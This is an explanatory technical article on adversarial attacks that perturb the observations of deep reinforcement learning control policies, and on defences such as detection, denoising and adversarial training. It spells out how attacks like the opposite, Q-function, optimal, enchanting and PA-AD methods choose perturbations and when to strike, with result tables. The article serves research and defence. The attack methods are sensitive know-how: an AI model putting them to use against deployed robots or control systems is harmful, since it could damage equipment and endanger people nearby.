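# Defending deep reinforcement learning policies against perturbed observations by detection and denoising

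## Trained control policies and what an observation attacker can change

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to control something, such as a robot, a vehicle or a game character. The network takes in numbers describing the current situation, selects an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the network so that it collects more reward. The trained network is a *policy*, a rule that maps observations to actions. Policies can make simulated robots walk and run well, but they can fail badly when someone slightly alters their observations. This is an *observation attack*, and the attacked policy is the *victim policy*.

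One way to protect a policy is to retrain it under attack. Another is to leave it unchanged and put two models in front of it: a *detector*, which flags altered observations, and a *denoiser*, which estimates the true observation. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence of the second kind for simulated walking and running robots.

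### One control step

Hopper is a standard test task in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, which documents the current version, describes a two-dimensional, one-legged figure whose torso, thigh, leg and foot are connected by three motorised hinges. The figure has to hop forward without falling over.

At each step the simulator holds the robot's physical state, which comes to twelve numbers: six positions and angles, and six velocities. The policy receives eleven of them, namely the height and tilt of the torso, the three joint angles and the six velocities. The missing number is the distance along the track. From these eleven inputs the policy computes three outputs, one torque for each hinge, each between −1 and 1. The simulator applies the torques for 0.008 seconds, works out the new state and pays a reward:

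reward = 1 + forward speed in metres per second − 0.001 × (sum of the squared torques)

The 1 is a bonus for staying upright. The cycle repeats up to 1,000 times, or eight simulated seconds, and the whole run is called an *episode*. An episode ends early if the torso sinks to 0.7 metres or tilts 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) in either direction.

A hopper that stood still for eight seconds would collect about 1,000 points. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured an average of 3,167 points for an ordinarily trained Hopper policy. If the robot stays up for the full eight seconds, that score corresponds to an average speed of roughly 2.2 metres per second.

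The mathematical model of this loop is the *Markov decision process*. Xiong and colleagues write it with seven parts:

- a set of states S and a set of actions A;
- a transition function T(s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s;
- a reward function R(s, a, s′);
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less;
- a set of observations O, and an observation function φ that turns a state into what the policy sees.

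"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. In Hopper, φ drops the distance along the track and clips very large velocities. The policy π maps O to A.

The *return* is the total reward collected in one episode. Training algorithms usually work with a discounted total, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, while the scores in the papers' tables are plain sums. The *value function* V(s) is the discounted total a policy can expect from state s onward. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the discounted total it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then continues as usual. For a policy without randomness, V(s) = Q(s, π(s)), because π(s) is the action the policy would choose anyway. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a recursion for Q called the Bellman equation, in which Q(s, a) equals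 the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected Q at the next step. This lets an algorithm learn Q from individual steps without waiting for whole episodes. Q is also useful to an attacker, who can use it to estimate how much reward the policy would lose by taking each wrong action.

Xiong and colleagues defend policies trained with two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) produces a policy that samples each action from a normal distribution centred on a preferred torque, and PPO limits how much a single update can change the probability of any action. Twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) trains a Q-function alongside a policy that gives one fixed action for each observation.

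### The five tasks

The other four robots, all documented by the Farama Foundation, follow the Hopper pattern with more joints. *Walker2D* is a hopper with a second leg, and it has to walk. *Half Cheetah* is a two-dimensional runner with two legs, *Ant* is a four-legged robot in three dimensions, and *Humanoid* is a figure with arms, legs and a torso.

| Task | Goal | Observed numbers | Torques | What ends an episode early |
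|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Hop forward on one leg | 11 | 3 | Torso at or below 0.7 m, or tilted by 0.2 rad |
| Walker2d | Walk forward on two legs | 17 | 6 | Torso outside 0.8–2.0 m, or tilted by more than 1 rad |
| HalfCheetah | Run forward as fast as possible | 17 | 6 | Nothing |
| Ant | Move forward on four legs | 111 | 8 | Torso outside 0.2–1.0 m |
| Humanoid | Walk forward fast without falling | 376 | 17 | Torso outside 1.0–2.0 m |

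The observation sizes for Ant and Humanoid come from Xiong and colleagues' experiments. Observations in the current versions have 105 and 348 numbers, because the foundation has since removed entries that were always zero.

Returns are hard to compare across tasks. Humanoid gives 5 points per step for staying upright, so a figure that stands still for a full episode earns around 5,000. HalfCheetah gives nothing for staying upright and penalizes running backward, so its return can be negative. A return of 1,000 is about what a motionless hopper gets, but it would be a collapse in performance for a humanoid.

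### The attack, formally

An observation attack adds one operation to the control step:

1. The observation function turns the true state s into the true observation o.
2. The attacker replaces o with an altered observation ô that lies within a distance ε of it.
3. The policy acts on what it receives: a = π(ô).
4. The environment moves from the true state s to a new state s′ according to T(s, a), and pays R(s, a, s′).

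In the fourth step, the altered observation affects the world only through the action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which gave this setting its standard formal treatment, illustrates it with a car that plans its route from a satellite position reading. If the reading is off, the car plans a sensible route from the wrong starting point and hits a wall.

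The number ε is the *attack budget*. Researchers usually measure distance by the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single coordinate:

B(o) = { ô : ‖ô − o‖∞ ≤ ε }

This set is usually called the ε-ball, although under this norm it is a box. The attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε at once, which in Humanoid means all 376 numbers. Xiong and colleagues use budgets of 0.075 for Hopper, 0.1 for Walker2d, and 0.15 for HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. The Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant budgets match those of Zhang and colleagues in 2021. The Walker2d budget is twice theirs, and the Humanoid budget is twice the one in the 2020 paper.

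How large a perturbation a budget of 0.075 allows depends on the units. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues apply it to normalised observations, after rescaling each coordinate to a common range. Xiong and colleagues do not state whether they do the same, and the difference could be large. In raw units, 0.075 radians of torso tilt is more than a third of the way from upright to the angle at which Hopper's episode ends, whereas 0.075 metres per second of forward speed is a very small change.

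Small budgets do damage because the attacker chooses the direction of the change. With ε at 0.075, uniform random noise cut the 2021 Hopper policy's return from 3,167 to 2,101, and an attacker that had learned which changes hurt most cut it to 636. The effect of random noise is not well settled, since the 2020 paper reports a higher Hopper return of 2,915 under noise at the same budget, but its strongest attack still cut the return to 733. Both returns under attack are below the 1,000 or so that a motionless hopper would earn, so the robot must have been falling over well before the eight-second episode ended or moving backward.

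### Why errors compound

A control policy's mistake can affect later steps because each action helps determine the next state, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next. Suppose an attacker makes the hopper's torso appear to lean back slightly when it is upright. The policy corrects for a lean that does not exist, and the torso tips forward. Even if the attacker does nothing at the next step, the policy has to recover from a worse position, perhaps one it seldom met in training. A few more perturbations of the same kind can tilt the torso past 0.2 radians.

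The policy then loses every reward it would have earned after the fall. At the clean policy's rate of about 3.2 points a step, a fall at step 200 loses about 2,500 points. HalfCheetah episodes never end early, so a policy can't lose reward this way, but a sustained attack can still steer the robot. Zhang and colleagues reduced a HalfCheetah policy's return from 7,117 without an attack to −660 by making the robot run the wrong way.

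Wu and colleagues note that, because of this delay between cause and effect, an attack on a controller may take several steps to affect the reward, which makes such attacks harder to design and evaluate. A perturbation that greatly changes the current action may do little harm, while a smaller one may end the episode if it comes at a critical moment.

The neural network is only part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper includes a small grid world in which the policy is a lookup table that is optimal when observations are true. Even so, an attacker who can only replace the agent's true square with a neighbouring one can repeatedly send the agent into a trap. Restoring the true square would protect this policy, but improving how a network reads its inputs would not, because the policy doesn't use a network.

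### Attacks that fall outside the definition

Many papers loosely say "state perturbation" when they mean a change to the observation, and Wu and colleagues' survey groups altered observations, altered environments and poisoned training data together as attacks on the state space. These distinctions matter for a defence that tries to recover the true observation.

An attack on *actions* alters the torques after the policy has chosen them. The observation was correct, so a denoiser has nothing to repair. An attack on *rewards* tampers with the training signal so that the policy learns the wrong behaviour. An attack on *training data* can plant a trigger, a pattern that later causes bad actions in a policy that otherwise behaves normally. Reward and training-data attacks both corrupt the policy before it is deployed, so a defence that assumes the trained policy is sound would leave the damage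 in place.

Changes to the environment are the easiest to confuse with observation attacks, because they also alter what the policy sees. Somebody can change a robot's mass or the friction of the floor. An opponent in a game can produce strange observations through moves it really makes. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, study an attacker who uses the policy network beforehand to find the most harmful changes but needs no access to the agent during the episode. In Overcooked, a cooking game, the attacker puts onions or dishes on empty counters, or onions in an empty pot, before the episode starts, and changes nothing afterwards. Wang and Liu measure distance by the number of objects placed, not by an ε on each coordinate, and allow only arrangements that could arise in normal play. Mainstream agents lost much of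 their reward under this attack.

In the kitchen with the misplaced onion, the observation is accurate, so a perfect denoiser would leave it unchanged and the policy would still fail. Detection and denoising can only help when the received observation differs from the true one.

### What the attacker knows and can do

A *threat model* states what a defender assumes about the attacker. Wu and colleagues classify attackers by the usual levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker can inspect the model, a black-box attacker cannot, and grey-box covers the cases in between. For control policies, it is more informative to specify which parts of the system the attacker has access to.

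An attacker with a copy of the policy network can compute which change within the budget moves the action furthest. With a Q-function as well, the attacker can look for the change that leads to the least valuable action. A TD3 policy often comes with a Q-function, but PPO does not train one, so the attacker has to learn it separately. Xiong and colleagues note that this is possible from ordinary, unattacked runs. An attacker who can see inside neither network can still train an attacking policy by trial and error, treating the victim as part of the environment. Zhang and colleagues produced the 636 on Hopper this way. The training requires a great many episodes with the victim running, which a real attacker might find harder to obtain than a stolen copy of the network. Attacks can also carry over from one victim to another. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in strategy games in which perturbations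 designed against one learning algorithm still worked on policies from others.

Attackers also differ in whether they know about the defence. In Xiong and colleagues' main results, the attackers do not know that a detector and a denoiser process observations before the policy receives them. An *adaptive attack* accounts for both and targets the whole defended system, which is a much harder test.

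Attackers also differ in how often they alter observations. Zhang and colleagues let theirs alter every one. Xiong and colleagues' attacker alters an observation only when the value function predicts a low future return, V(o) < C, as when a running robot is about to fall. They tuned the threshold C to lower returns about as much as in the 2021 paper while attacking as few steps as possible. A detector facing this attacker has to judge each step separately, since an episode can mix true and altered observations.

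All of these attackers can read the true observation and overwrite it before the policy acts, which in Hopper means 125 times per simulated second. Wang and Liu object to this requirement of real-time access, which is why they turned to moving objects instead. The literature has little on how an intruder would get this access. Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who can reach the agent's "observation channels" directly or infer what passes through them, but they don't specify a sensor or communication link. Zhang and colleagues point to satellite positioning and to sensor error in general, and Xiong and colleagues to sensor errors, weather, terrain and obstacles around a drone. Most of these are natural sources of error rather than ways for an intruder to gain access. In the MuJoCo experiments, the software changes the numbers on their way to the policy without anyone breaking into a sensor.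 Wang and Liu do cite earlier work that transferred adversarial attacks to physical robots. For the simulated results, the more cautious reading is that of Zhang and colleagues, who treat the attacker as the worst measurement error that could occur within ε.

### Collecting attacked data online or offline

A denoiser learns from pairs of altered and true observations. Xiong and colleagues distinguish two ways of producing the altered observations by whether collecting the data requires executing actions in the environment.

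*Online sampling* under attack records the real consequences of the attack, because the policy receives ô and acts on it, and the robot goes wherever that action takes it. A successful attack flips the ant onto its back or drops the humanoid on the floor, and training would repeat this many times. A fall in a simulator only uses computing time, but on hardware it can break the robot or hurt somebody nearby. Xiong and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation, so their safety argument concerns robots they did not test.

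In *offline sampling*, the researchers first run the policy in the normal environment without an attack and store the observations. They then compute an altered version of each stored observation, without sending any action to a robot. This step, called *offline augmentation*, works for any attack that needs only the observation and either the policy or the Q-function. It does not work for attacks that must learn from the victim's failures or plan against the live environment.

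Offline sampling still takes a lot of running time. For Hopper, Xiong and colleagues recorded 10,000 clean trajectories of 1,000 observations each, which at 0.008 seconds a step is about 22 hours of uninterrupted hopping. Offline sampling can also miss states that the robot reaches under attack, because errors compound. Every altered observation in the data set is close to a state that the healthy policy visits on a good run. After twenty bad steps, the robot may be leaning at an angle that the recording doesn't contain, and the denoiser has to estimate the true observation there too.

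## How the main attacks choose a perturbation

An attacker with a budget of ε can send the policy any observation in the box around the true one. Many points in that box do little harm, so the attacker needs a rule for finding a harmful one. Xiong and colleagues test their defence against four families of attacks: opposite, Q-function, optimal and enchanting. These differ in what the attacker must know, how far ahead the attacker plans, and whether a defender can reproduce the attack on recorded data.

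### The opposite attack

The simplest rule is to move the action as far as possible from the one the policy would have chosen:

ô = argmax over ô in B(o) of ℓ(o, ô)

Here "argmax" means the ô that makes ℓ largest. For a TD3 policy, ℓ is the ordinary distance between the two actions, ‖π(o) − π(ô)‖₂. For a PPO policy, π(o) stands for the centre of the normal distribution from which the policy samples, and

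ℓ(o, ô) = (π(o) − π(ô))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (π(o) − π(ô))

The covariance matrix Σ describes how widely the policy spreads its actions around the centre. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives more weight to a shift in a torque that the policy holds steady than in one that it varies a lot. If Σ stays fixed, ℓ is exactly twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two action distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ.

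This attack needs only a copy of the policy network. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to a 2017 paper by Huang and colleagues, who lowered the probability of the agent's preferred action in games with few possible moves. In a 2020 paper on state observations, Zhang and colleagues introduced Maximal Action Difference, a version that also works with continuous torques.

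There is no formula for the worst point in the box for a neural network, so attackers search for it with gradients. The fast gradient sign method checks whether a small increase in each coordinate would raise or lower ℓ, then moves every coordinate by the full ε in the harmful direction. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps and clips the result back into the box after each one. The opposite attack has to start from a slightly randomised observation, because at ô = o the two actions coincide and there is no gradient to follow. Neither gradient method is guaranteed to find the worst point, so a stronger search might lower the returns reported in the papers' tables.

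According to a theorem in the 2020 paper, the value a policy can lose is at most a constant times the largest change that any allowed perturbation makes to its action distribution. Changing the action is therefore a sensible aim for an attack, because if no perturbation changes the actions much, none can do much damage. However, a large change of action can be harmless or even helpful.

### The Q-function attack

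The second rule looks for the least valuable action instead of the most different one:

ô = argmin over ô in B(o) of Q(o, π(ô))

The true observation o stays as the first argument because the attack changes only the action. Sun and colleagues credit this approach to Pattanaik and colleagues (2018), and Xiong and colleagues also cite Kos and Song (2017).

The attacker needs the policy network and a Q-function, and the attack's success depends on how accurate the Q-function's estimates are. If the attacker must fit the Q-function separately, as with PPO, small errors can lead the search towards actions that are not actually bad. The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues addressed this with the Robust SARSA attack, which first trains a more stable Q-function and then chooses perturbations that minimise its value.

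### A worked example

Suppose a policy observes two numbers, x and y, and outputs one action, a = 4x − 3y. An attack can change each number by at most ε = 0.1. If x = 0.4 and y = 0.2, the clean action is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.

The attacker raises the action the most by adding 0.1 to x and subtracting 0.1 from y, which increases it by 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The opposite changes lower it by 0.7, so the attacker can produce any action between 0.3 and 1.7.

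Suppose the best action is 1.5 and an action's value falls with the square of its distance from 1.5, so that Q = −(a − 1.5)².

| Action | Distance from the clean action | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | −1.44 |
| 1.0 (clean) | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1.7 | 0.7 | −0.04 |

Both extremes are equally far from the clean action, so the opposite attack can select either one. If it selects 1.7, the policy's action is better than the clean one. The Q-function attack selects 0.3.

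The same example shows why random noise is so much weaker than a chosen perturbation. If x and y each receive uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1, their effects partly cancel, and the action varies with a standard deviation of only about 0.29. The gap grows with the number of inputs. For a linear policy that weights n inputs equally, the worst perturbation moves the action by √(3n) times the standard deviation under noise, a factor of about 6 for Hopper's 11 inputs and 34 for Humanoid's 376. Real policies are not linear, but Sun and colleagues' measurements fit this pattern. Random noise reduced a Hopper policy's return by about a third, and reduced an Ant policy's return, with 111 inputs and twice the budget, by only 7%.

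### The optimal attack

The opposite attack considers only the current step. The Q-function attack accounts for later steps too, but its Q-function assumes that the policy continues without interference, so it estimates the damage as if the attacker would stop after this step. In the example, an action of 1.7 might be a slight overshoot that the policy would correct at once if it were no longer under attack. If the attacker can turn the overshoot into a fall at the next step, 1.7 was the more harmful choice. Sun and colleagues call step-by-step attacks "myopic" and prove that they can miss the strongest adversary.

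The optimal attack replaces the rule with a second policy, π_adv, trained to do harm. It receives the true observation and outputs a change Δ, and a projection clips the result to the budget:

ô = proj_B(o + Δ), with Δ = π_adv(o)

The adversary learns by the usual trial and error, but its reward is the negative of the victim's. The 2020 paper showed that finding the best adversary against a fixed victim is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues solved this problem approximately for the MuJoCo robots and presented ATLA, a defence that alternates between training the victim and training such an adversary.

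"Optimal" describes the adversary's goal, which it may not reach, because the adversary is itself a deep reinforcement-learning policy and can train badly. Its task may also be larger than the victim's. For example, the Humanoid policy outputs 17 torques, while its adversary has to output 376 changes to the observation.

### The enchanting attack

In the *enchanting attack*, the attacker decides what the victim should do and then searches for an observation that makes the victim do it. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) introduced the attack for Atari games. It combines a model that predicts future video frames with a planner to lure the agent into a state chosen in advance. In three of the five games, it succeeded more than 70% of the time within 40 steps.

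Xiong and colleagues adapted the idea to robots and dropped the target state, so their planner simply looks for actions that make the robot perform badly. They use a cross-entropy planner, which samples many action sequences, keeps the most harmful ones, samples new sequences around those and repeats. The attacker takes the first action of the resulting plan, a*, and solves

ô = argmin over ô in B(o) of ‖π(ô) − a*‖₂

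The attacker replans at every step because the robot rarely ends up exactly where the attacker had planned. One reason is that the budget may be too small to produce the planned action. In the worked example, if the planner returned −1, the attacker could only lower the action to 0.3.

### Which attacks work on recorded data

| Attack | What the attacker looks for | What the attacker needs | Can run on recorded data |
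|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | Largest change in the action | Policy network | Yes |
| Q-function | Action with the lowest Q | Policy network and Q-function | Yes |
| Optimal | Lowest return over the episode | Many episodes with the victim under attack | No |
| Enchanting | Closest match to a planned harmful action | Policy network, and a planner that can try out actions | No |

Only the opposite and Q-function attacks suit offline augmentation. Training an optimal adversary requires risky runs, even though the trained adversary could then alter stored observations. Xiong and colleagues exclude the enchanting attack because generating or applying a plan usually requires running the robot under attack. Their denoiser therefore trains only on opposite and Q-function perturbations and has to handle the other two attacks without having trained on them.

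### When to strike

An attacker who cannot alter every observation, or who wants to avoid notice, has to choose which steps to perturb. Lin and colleagues called this a strategically-timed attack. By perturbing only 25% of the steps in an episode, they significantly reduced the scores of agents trained with two standard algorithms, DQN and A3C, in all five games they tested.

Xiong and colleagues' attacker instead attacks whenever the value function V(o) falls below the threshold C. PPO already trains a value function, and one can be computed from TD3's Q-function. A low value may mean that the robot is about to fall, or only that the policy performs poorly in that region.

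The rule is convenient but crude, because V estimates the reward still to come, not how much of it an attacker could take away. A hopper that is already toppling has a low value, and attacking it gains nothing. A hopper landing at full speed may have a high value even though one wrong torque would bring it down. An attacker with a Q-function could compare the Q-values of the clean action and the worst action it could induce. In the worked example, the difference is 1.44 − 0.25 = 1.19. The threshold also makes attacks cluster, because a successful attack leaves the robot in a lower-value state, where another attack is more likely.

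*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents with a *world model*, provides the most detailed measurements of timing. Such agents learn to predict how their surroundings will change, and carry an internal estimate of the current situation from one step to the next. In the benchmark, agents see camera images and attackers alter the pixels. The timing tests covered four simulated control tasks. Each score is an average over several budgets, including zero, and a score of 1 means full marks at every budget. The scores below are for R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four agents, under an attack on its value estimates.

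| Frames attacked | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.442 |
| First half of the episode | 0.678 |
| Every second frame | 0.678 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.737 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.890 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.940 |

A precise attack on every fourth frame did only slightly more harm than random noise on every frame, which gave 0.912. The rows for the first half, the second half and every second frame have the same number of attacked frames, and the attack on the second half hurt least. The benchmark's explanation is that early errors enter the agent's memory and persist after the attack stops. An early attack also leaves more time for errors to have ordinary physical consequences, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

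Attacking every fourth frame perturbs 25% of the frames, the same share that Lin and colleagues attacked with much greater effect. The agents, tasks and budgets differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that one well-timed perturbation does as much harm as several at fixed intervals.

### How far returns fall without a defence

Xiong and colleagues ran all four attacks against ten undefended policies, one TD3 and one PPO policy for each robot.

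| Policy | No attack | Opposite | Q-function | Optimal | Enchanting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 3,607 | 390 | 960 | 267 | 1,629 |
| Hopper, PPO | 3,206 | 271 | 700 | 247 | 217 |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 4,719 | 751 | 478 | 187 | 762 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,007 | 241 | 3,510 | −38 | 1,582 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 9,790 | 1,770 | 1,603 | 1,017 | 1,802 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 8,069 | 1,072 | 1,665 | 833 | 274 |
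| Ant, TD3 | 5,805 | 603 | −46 | −893 | 522 |
| Ant, PPO | 5,698 | −351 | −157 | 558 | 196 |
| Humanoid, TD3 | 5,531 | 431 | 454 | 585 | 420 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,568 | 531 | 406 | 415 | 396 |

The optimal attack cut the Walker2d TD3 policy's return from 4,719 to 187 and the Ant TD3 policy's return from 5,805 to −893. In every row, the strongest attack left at most slightly more than a tenth of the clean return. The Humanoid TD3 policy earns about 5.5 points a step without an attack, so its 420 points under the enchanting attack equal about 76 steps of normal walking, out of a possible 1,000.

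Despite its name, the optimal attack was the strongest in only five of the ten cases. The enchanting attack was the strongest in four and the opposite attack in one. The optimal attack was the weakest of the four against the Ant PPO policy and the Humanoid TD3 policy. Ant and Humanoid have by far the largest observations, which fits the view that an adversary with a large output is hard to train, but the optimal attack was the strongest against the Ant TD3 policy.

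The Q-function attack on the Walker2d PPO policy was the weakest in the table, lowering the policy's score only from 4,007 to 3,510. The opposite attack, which uses no estimate of value, lowered it to 241. The Q-function attack therefore missed far more harmful perturbations that were available within the budget. Xiong and colleagues do not explain this result. One plausible cause is a poor Q-function, since PPO does not supply one.

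These figures come from attacks made only at selected steps. Xiong and colleagues tuned the value threshold to match the damage in the 2021 paper, so the size of the falls is partly their choice. The table shows that attacking some of the steps can ruin these policies, but it does not show the most damage that attacking every step could do. The paper also does not report what share of the steps came under attack.

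### PA-AD: choosing a direction, then a perturbation

Sun and colleagues set out to keep the long view of the optimal attack while giving the adversary less to learn. Their method is called Policy Adversarial Actor Director, or PA-AD. A learned "director" chooses which way to push the victim's behaviour, and an "actor", which is an optimisation routine and learns nothing, finds the observation that does it. For a robot with continuous torques, one step runs as follows:

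1. The director receives the true state and outputs a target action â.
2. The actor searches the box for the observation whose action is closest to the target: ô = argmin ‖π(ô) − â‖.
3. The victim acts on ô, and the environment pays a reward r.
4. The director receives −r and updates itself.

The second step uses the enchanting attack's formula, but the target comes from the director instead of a planner. A planner has to search for harmful actions again at every step, whereas the director learns over many episodes which ones work.

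The director outputs one number per torque, which is 8 for Ant, whereas an adversary that perturbs observations directly has to output 111. The linear example has a single action, so the director would only have to learn when to push it up and when to push it down.

A theorem justifies searching over directions alone. Sun and colleagues consider the set of policies that an attacker could turn the victim into within the budget, and prove that at least one of the most harmful lies on the set's outer boundary, so an attacker with the right direction can use the whole budget without weakening the attack. They also prove that a perfect director would yield the strongest possible attack. The proofs cover problems with finitely many states and assume perfect solutions, so they support the design but don't guarantee that any particular trained director will find the strongest attack.

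They attacked ordinarily trained PPO policies, using the setting and budgets of the 2021 paper. Their baselines correspond closely to three of the four families: Maximal Action Difference to the opposite attack, Robust SARSA to the Q-function attack, and the 2021 paper's learned adversary to the optimal attack.

| Task | ε | No attack | Random noise | Opposite | Q-function | Optimal | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
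| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Here the attack families rank as theory predicts. In all four tasks, attacks that estimate value did more damage than attacks that only change the action, and attacks learned over whole episodes did the most. Xiong and colleagues found a much less consistent ranking, perhaps because they chose when to attack and targeted a different set of policies. A defender therefore has to test against several attacks rather than treat one as the worst case.

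PA-AD was the strongest attack on three of the robots. The largest gain was on Ant, where the reduction from 111 outputs to 8 helps most. The directly learned adversary did better on HalfCheetah, but both results vary so much between episodes that it is uncertain which attack is stronger there. PA-AD also needs the victim's network for its second step, whereas the learned adversary can treat the victim as a black box.

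The difference is larger with camera images, because a direct adversary would have to output a whole image. In the Atari game Pong, PA-AD lowered a DQN agent's score from 21 to −21, the lowest possible, while a direct adversary with the same amount of training lowered it only to 20. The budget was 0.0002 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or about a twentieth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. Storing the attacked image in that format would therefore round the perturbation away. The result shows how sensitive the network is, but an attacker tampering with a real camera feed would need a larger budget.

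### Attacks on recent systems

Newer research attacks more realistic robots and other kinds of agent, and undefended systems still fail. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked PPO policies for simulated versions of two commercial four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal. Like PA-AD, their attack, STAR, learns one part of the problem and calculates the rest. It learns which observed numbers matter most in the current state, concentrates the perturbation on them, and uses the victim's gradients to calculate the direction of each change.

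The attack cut Aliengo's average reward per step by 34%, from 0.941 to 0.622, while random noise of the same size cut it by 1.5%. The robot also fell over about three times as often. ANYmal's reward dropped by 37%, from 1.141 to 0.714. (The paper reports 45%, apparently from dividing the drop by Aliengo's clean reward.) The attack was only modestly stronger than older methods. The best standard gradient attack cut Aliengo's reward to 0.674, and the difference between the two results is smaller than the usual variation between episodes.

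These drops in reward are much smaller than those on the MuJoCo robots, but the robots, budgets and reward formulas all differ, so the comparison does not show that the newer policies are more robust. The paper calls its perturbations stealthy because they leave unimportant numbers mostly unchanged. SHIFT and the so-called illusory attacks aim for a different kind of stealth, in which the altered observations must also look plausible to a detector.

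*ARB4WM* extends the evidence to world-model agents. Zhang, Tan and colleagues tested four relatives of Dreamer, a well-known agent of this type, on 20 simulated tasks. Without an attack the agents succeeded in 97% to 100% of robot-arm tasks and scored 859 to 943 out of 1,000 on the others. The benchmark then compared five attacks, each aimed at a different part of the agent, and counted which did most harm in each of the 80 pairings of agent and task:

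| Aim of the attack | Strongest in |
|---|---|
| Lower the agent's estimate of future reward | 32 of 80 |
| Make its choice of action more random | 28 of 80 |
| Change its distribution of actions | 12 of 80 |
| Shift its internal estimate of the situation | 4 of 80 |
| Set its predictions against what it observes | 4 of 80 |

The attack in the third row is the counterpart of the opposite attack, and it was the most damaging in only 15% of cases. Testing with it alone would usually have overstated an agent's robustness.

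The winning attack looks for an image to which the agent assigns a low value, whereas the Q-function attack described above looks for an image that produces a low-value action. The paper suggests that a corrupted value estimate leads the agent to avoid useful actions. But the attacks took place after training, when this type of agent chooses its actions from its internal estimate without using the value network. It seems more likely that an image with a low value also looks like a failing situation to the rest of the agent, which then acts as if it were in one.

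In the one task where the researchers tested whether perturbations transfer between agents, images altered to attack Dreamer-InfoNCE lowered the scores of the other three agents by about three quarters of the full score, averaged over perturbation budgets. An attacker may therefore not need the victim's network if a similar one is available.

*Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (Yin, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on *diffusion policies*, which generate a short sequence of movements by starting from random numbers and refining them in stages. Human operators altered the camera images in real time to steer the robots to targets of their choice, rather than to make the policies fail. They succeeded in 40 of 40 trials on each of four tasks, three simulated and one with a physical wheeled robot. The goal resembles that of the original enchanting attack, with a person in place of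 the planner. The refinement stages gave no protection because they clean up the movements, not the image on which the movements depend.

The conditions favoured the attacker. Yin and colleagues had full access to the policies in advance and inserted their changes digitally into the video stream, even for the physical robot. The changes covered a quarter of the image and could shift each pixel by up to a quarter of its range, far more than the changes that the budgets in the MuJoCo experiments are meant to represent. The policies had also learned by imitating demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that an intruder who already controls a robot's video feed may be able to control the robot's actions, but it does not test how the intruder would gain access to the feed.

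## Training the policy under attack

The alternative to filtering observations is to change the policy. One group of methods penalises a policy for reacting strongly to small changes in its input. Another lets an attacker alter the observations throughout training, so that the policy learns to collect reward despite the changes. Both require control over the policy's training. The second also requires the robot to run under attack, and often fall, which detection and denoising are meant to avoid.

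### The state-adversarial decision process

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues added an attacker to the ordinary Markov decision process and called the result a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, or SA-MDP. It keeps the usual states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor, and adds a sixth part, B. For each state s, B(s) is the set of states that the attacker may show the policy in place of s. The model treats whatever the policy normally observes as the state, so it needs no separate observation function.

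The attacker is a fixed rule ν that uses only the current state s to pick one state ν(s) from B(s) for the policy to see. This covers the gradient attacks described earlier but not attackers that take their own past actions into account.

For a fixed policy, the value under the strongest attacker satisfies a version of the Bellman equation in which the attacker picks the worst observation at every step:

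V_worst(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of E[R(s, a, s′) + γ V_worst(s′)], with a drawn from π(· | ŝ)

Zhang and colleagues proved that this equation has exactly one solution and that repeated substitution converges on it. Finding the best policy is harder because one may not exist. Their example has three states in a ring, S1, S2 and S3, and an agent that can stay or move to the next state. The agent earns 1 point for moving out of S1, 1 point for staying in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. With γ = 0.99, earning 1 point at every step gives a value of 100. The attacker can show the agent any state in place of the true one. The table gives each policy's value under the strongest attack.

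| Policy | Starting in S1 | Starting in S2 | Starting in S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in S1, stay in S2 and S3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The first policy earns 100 from every state when nobody attacks. Under attack it earns nothing. The attacker shows S2 when the agent is in S1 and shows S1 when the agent is anywhere else, so the agent always takes the wrong action. The other three policies ignore their observations, so no attack can affect them.

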